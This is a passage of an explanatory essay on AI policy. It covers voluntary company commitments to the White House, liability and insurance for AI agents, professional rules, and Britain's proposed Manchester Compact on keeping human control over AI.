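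Korzekwa doubts that the temptations were as strong as they look. The world would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. Companies can probably keep more of the value of AI. Breaking a rule about AI is also easier to hide, since a data center that trains a dangerous model may look like one that updates a search engine. Changes to an agent's permissions are even harder to see, because a company can make them in a settings menu.

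### How companies kept their promises to the White House

AI companies have already made joint promises without any enforcement. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models for dangers, to protect the weights from theft and to publish the models' limitations.

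In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

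The companies earned 53.3 percent of the available points on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple last with 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten averaged 40.7 percent.

Protection of model weights scored worst, with 11 of the 16 companies getting no points. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it describes. Some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to protect. Others may keep their security measures private to avoid helping thieves. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, and doesn't establish that a company broke its promise.

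The companies scored best, at 92.2 percent, on a commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them make no audio or visual models and so met it automatically. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only Anthropic described a program to detect insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies also earned points for things they would have done without any promise, so the average may overstate how much the commitments changed their behavior.

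Few of the promises required a company to give up a product or withhold an ability, so the study is only indirect evidence about abstention, and its data are two years old. It does show that, for a large share of the promises, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept them, even though the promises were made to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to publish evidence. Competitors need that evidence too, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has less reason to hold back.

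### Liability and insurance

Companies can already be held liable for harm their AI systems cause. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Those rules put the cost of a defect mainly on the maker, so they give developers more reason for caution than they give the companies that use their agents. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

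In the invented example, full liability raises the company's expected loss from $3 million back to $6 million, which is enough to make it abstain if it has no rivals. If rivals' agents are taking its business, acting is still worth $7 million, and liability alone doesn't change the decision. Liability has even less effect on a company that couldn't pay the full damages. If the company owns only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million a year.

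Insurance can weaken liability. If an insurer would pay for all the harm and charges the same premium whether or not the company uses agents, the company has almost no financial reason to abstain. Excluding AI from the policy puts the risk back on the company. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI.

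A broad insurance exclusion for AI discourages AI in general more than agents in particular. A company that only lets AI draft letters could lose its cover for a harmful letter, just as it could for an agent's mistake, so limiting AI to drafts does little to protect its cover. An insurer could instead charge less if a person has to approve every payment. It would need to know how often agents cause losses and how many of those losses an approver prevents to set that price, and public data on both are poor.

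### Professional rules and laws

Professional rules limit competition more directly because they apply to everyone in the profession. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they must check AI-assisted work as thoroughly as the task requires and remain responsible for it. State authorities can discipline a lawyer who neglects these duties, so a careful firm has some protection against rivals that would skip the check to save money. But the advice doesn't forbid agents, and a lawyer can satisfy it with a hasty review. Software companies have no comparable licensing body.

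A law can remove the prisoner's dilemma. If neither of the two companies in the example may let its agent act, neither loses $3 million to the other. Each company gains only $1 million a year by acting, so an expected fine slightly above that would deter it, provided it also bears the harm. If half the harm falls on outsiders, the fine has to exceed $4 million.

Some laws of this kind are in force. Most US states in effect require a licensed person to issue each prescription, although Utah waived that rule for Doctronic. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to avoid purely automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Federal legislation to limit the speed of AI development, which Amodei outlined in November, is only a proposal.

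### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

National law cannot stop a company from losing business to competitors abroad. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

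- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is a proposal, and the announcement mentions no penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

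As worded, the compact would not require anybody to withhold the ability to act. People who can notice a problem and step in count as humans on the loop, so a shop could let its agent issue refunds alone as long as somebody could stop it. Being able to stop stronger models may be hard to guarantee. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The word "control" can also be interpreted in different ways, as in the nuclear powers' promises.

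In the race model, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, which is one reason to be careful about disclosure. Rivals would learn this from a public report of a dangerous new ability. Independent experts could avoid the problem by checking a developer's precautions without publishing what its models can do. The main benefit of such checks, which the model omits, is that companies that can trust the results have less reason to cut their own precautions for fear that others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, working on joint projects and making agreements to escape the equilibrium.

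Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the United States and China to join any compact. Most leading developers are in those two countries, so a compact without them would leave those companies free to compete as they do now.
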